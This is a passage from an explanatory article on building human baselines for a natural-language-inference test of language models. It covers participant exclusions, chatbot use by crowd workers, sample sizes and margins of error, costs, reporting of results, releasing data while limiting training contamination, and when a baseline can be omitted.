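Response times can help too, but the right limits may depend on the task. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) excluded people with response times under a second or over a minute. On an NLI diagnostic, the upper limit might exclude people who were thinking hard about a double negation, so this team sets only a lower limit.

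In that study, the researchers replaced all 39 people they excluded, which kept 40 speakers for each of 12 languages. Replacing people matters here too, because otherwise some items would have fewer answers than others. The team plans to recruit about 115 people to keep 100, because Morosi and colleagues excluded 14% of their participants.

AI use is probably a small problem on a good platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT to help with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The 1% figure may be too low because most of the workers also used other chatbots, or too high because all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly.

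Participants can use chatbots even on a test that requires only clicks. About half of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's detector for chatbot use checks only open-ended questions. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the team keeps sessions short and avoids large bonuses.

A fair baseline also asks people not to use AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected under 10% of the Prolific participants in their basic survey of using it, and none of the 50 they had asked not to. With groups of 50, the difference could be due to chance, but adding the request takes little effort. Disabling copy and paste, by contrast, made the answers worse on Mechanical Turk.

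Each person labels 60 items, three from each phenomenon, in random order. If two items contain the same sentences with premise and hypothesis swapped, they go to different people. The team needs 20 answers for each of the 300 items, or 6,000 in total, which requires 100 people.

Some recent baselines have only a few answers per question. For *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, 24 people each answered 100 of 640 questions, which gave two to five answers per question. The researchers scored the models on the same questions and averaged the results the same way, so the overall comparison is well matched. But if only two people answer a right-or-wrong question, measured human accuracy on that question can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

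### What 6,000 answers can establish

The baseline's precision depends on the claim it is used to support. The table gives 95% margins of error for an average accuracy of 76%, assuming that accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between people and 20 between items.

| Human accuracy on | Margin for these items | Margin for other items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 19 points | not applicable |
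| One phenomenon | 4 points | 11 points |
| The whole suite | 1 point | 3 points |

With 20 answers per item, the team can estimate people's overall accuracy on the suite but can't rank individual items with much confidence. Reducing the margin of error for a single item to 10 points would take about 70 answers per item, which would require 350 people.

More answers would hardly help with claims about a phenomenon in general. Even with 350 people, the margin for other items of the same kind would fall only from 11 points to 10. It would fall to 8 if the team kept 100 people but wrote 30 items per phenomenon and collected ten answers for each, but the margin on each item would then grow to 26 points. The team therefore has to decide before collecting answers whether it cares more about particular items or about phenomena.

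At 10 seconds per item, 6,000 answers take about 17 hours, which costs about $280 at the $17 an hour that Nangia and Bowman paid. With instructions, practice and checks, each session takes perhaps 20 minutes, so paying 115 participants and ten pilot testers costs about $710. If the platform adds a third, the total is about $940, not counting the linguists' and researchers' time. With 70 answers per item, the total would be about $3,100.

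### One set of answers, four headlines

Suppose people answer 200 of the 300 items correctly 90% of the time, another 60 items 60% of the time, and the last 40 items 30% of the time. The average person then scores 76%. The model gets 240 items right, or 80%, including 30 of the 40 that most people miss. All four headlines in this table fit the data, but each omits something that the sentence beside it includes.

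| Headline | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| The model beats people | "On these 300 items, the model scored 80% and 100 native speakers who had practised the task averaged 76%, with a margin of 1 point." |
| People beat the model | "Majority votes of five people were right on 82% of the 300 items, and a single run of the model on 80%." |
| People win once bad items are gone | "Without the 40 items on which most people rejected the gold label, people averaged 83% and the model scored 81%. On all 300 items, they scored 76% and 80%." |
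| The model can't handle double negation | "On 15 items with double negation, people averaged 78%, with a margin of 4 points, and the model got 6 right. This was the widest gap among the 20 phenomena." |

The result in the first row should come first because it matches the sentence the team registered in advance. The 4-point lead is larger than the margin of error for these items. But if the team wants to generalise to other items of the same kind, the margin of error on the gap grows to about 5 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

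Dropping the 40 disputed items reverses the result, so the team needs a better reason to drop them than the fact that most people missed them. It can ask the linguists to recheck those items, still without seeing the model's answers, and remove only the mislabeled ones.

The result for double negation may be due to chance. In 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant even if people and the model are equally good at everything. The team should either name the phenomena of interest in advance or use a stricter threshold.

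### Releasing the answers

Readers can check such choices only if they have the data. *BLiMP-RO* describes a planned release of the exact text of 528 items, the order of the answer options, the exclusions with reasons, people's accuracy on each item, and every model's score on each item and run. Item accuracies don't show how much people differ from one another, so the team in the example should also release every individual answer, with an anonymous participant number, the person's level of education and the response time. Participants have to agree to this before they start.

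Publishing the items makes it easier for future models to train on them. As a compromise, the team could publish ten items per phenomenon and keep five private, while releasing people's answers to all 15, identified only by item number. If a later model scores higher on the public items than on the private ones, by a much wider margin than people do, contamination is a likely reason.

### Expense, scarce experts and ageing

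Ying and colleagues acknowledge that collecting human judgments takes a lot of time and money. This is a weak excuse for a small NLI diagnostic, since the example costs under $1,000. It is a better one for large test sets, where twenty answers for each of 20,000 items would cost about $19,000 for the answering time alone. For those, researchers can draw a few hundred items at random and compare people and the model on that sample.

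Experts are harder to find and cost more. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 biologists have up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, which could come to $24,000 before bonuses. Linguists can label NLI items in much less time, but many of those who know the phenomena best also know the published suites. Three linguists are enough to check gold labels but too few to estimate expert performance. If the standard deviation between experts were 5 points, the margin of error would be almost 6 points however many items they labelled.

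Human baselines also become outdated, because measurement conditions change faster than human performance does. People's understanding of short sentences probably changes little in a few years, and McCaslin and colleagues consider human performance a steadier point of comparison than the latest models. But in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected over 80% of participants in their basic Mechanical Turk survey of using AI. Repeating an older study there at that time could have produced a very different score even if human ability had not changed.

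Researchers should therefore report when they collected their baselines and repeat part of them now and then. In the example, 20 new people could label the same 60 items for about $150. A change in average accuracy of more than about 4 points would suggest that the participants or their working methods had changed.

### When to do without a human baseline

McCaslin and colleagues accept two kinds of reason for omitting a human baseline. Collecting one may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or the baseline may be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or because weaker models already score far above experts. Researchers who claim that items are trivial should test them on at least a few people. The HANS items, for example, are short and simple, but crowd workers got about a quarter of them wrong.

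Many questions about NLI don't require a human baseline. Researchers can compare two models, or two versions of one model, on the same items. They can also show that a model changes its answer when they replace "doctor" with "lawyer" in an item where the profession is irrelevant. If a company needs a model that misreads negation less than once in 1,000 sentences, it should test the model against that limit, because matching people would not be enough if people misread it more often.

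Ying and colleagues do not extend their advice to tasks such as proving theorems, because the answers to these are right or wrong whatever people think. Some NLI items are similar, because logic and a stated set of rules determine their labels. A model's score on such items can be interpreted without a human baseline, but the score alone does not justify calling the model "human-level".

A model's score still needs a point of comparison when there is no human baseline. The easiest choice is another model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers always compare a new model with a slightly older one, readers may not notice how capable both have become. A fixed target, such as the highest error rate acceptable for a particular use, avoids this problem.
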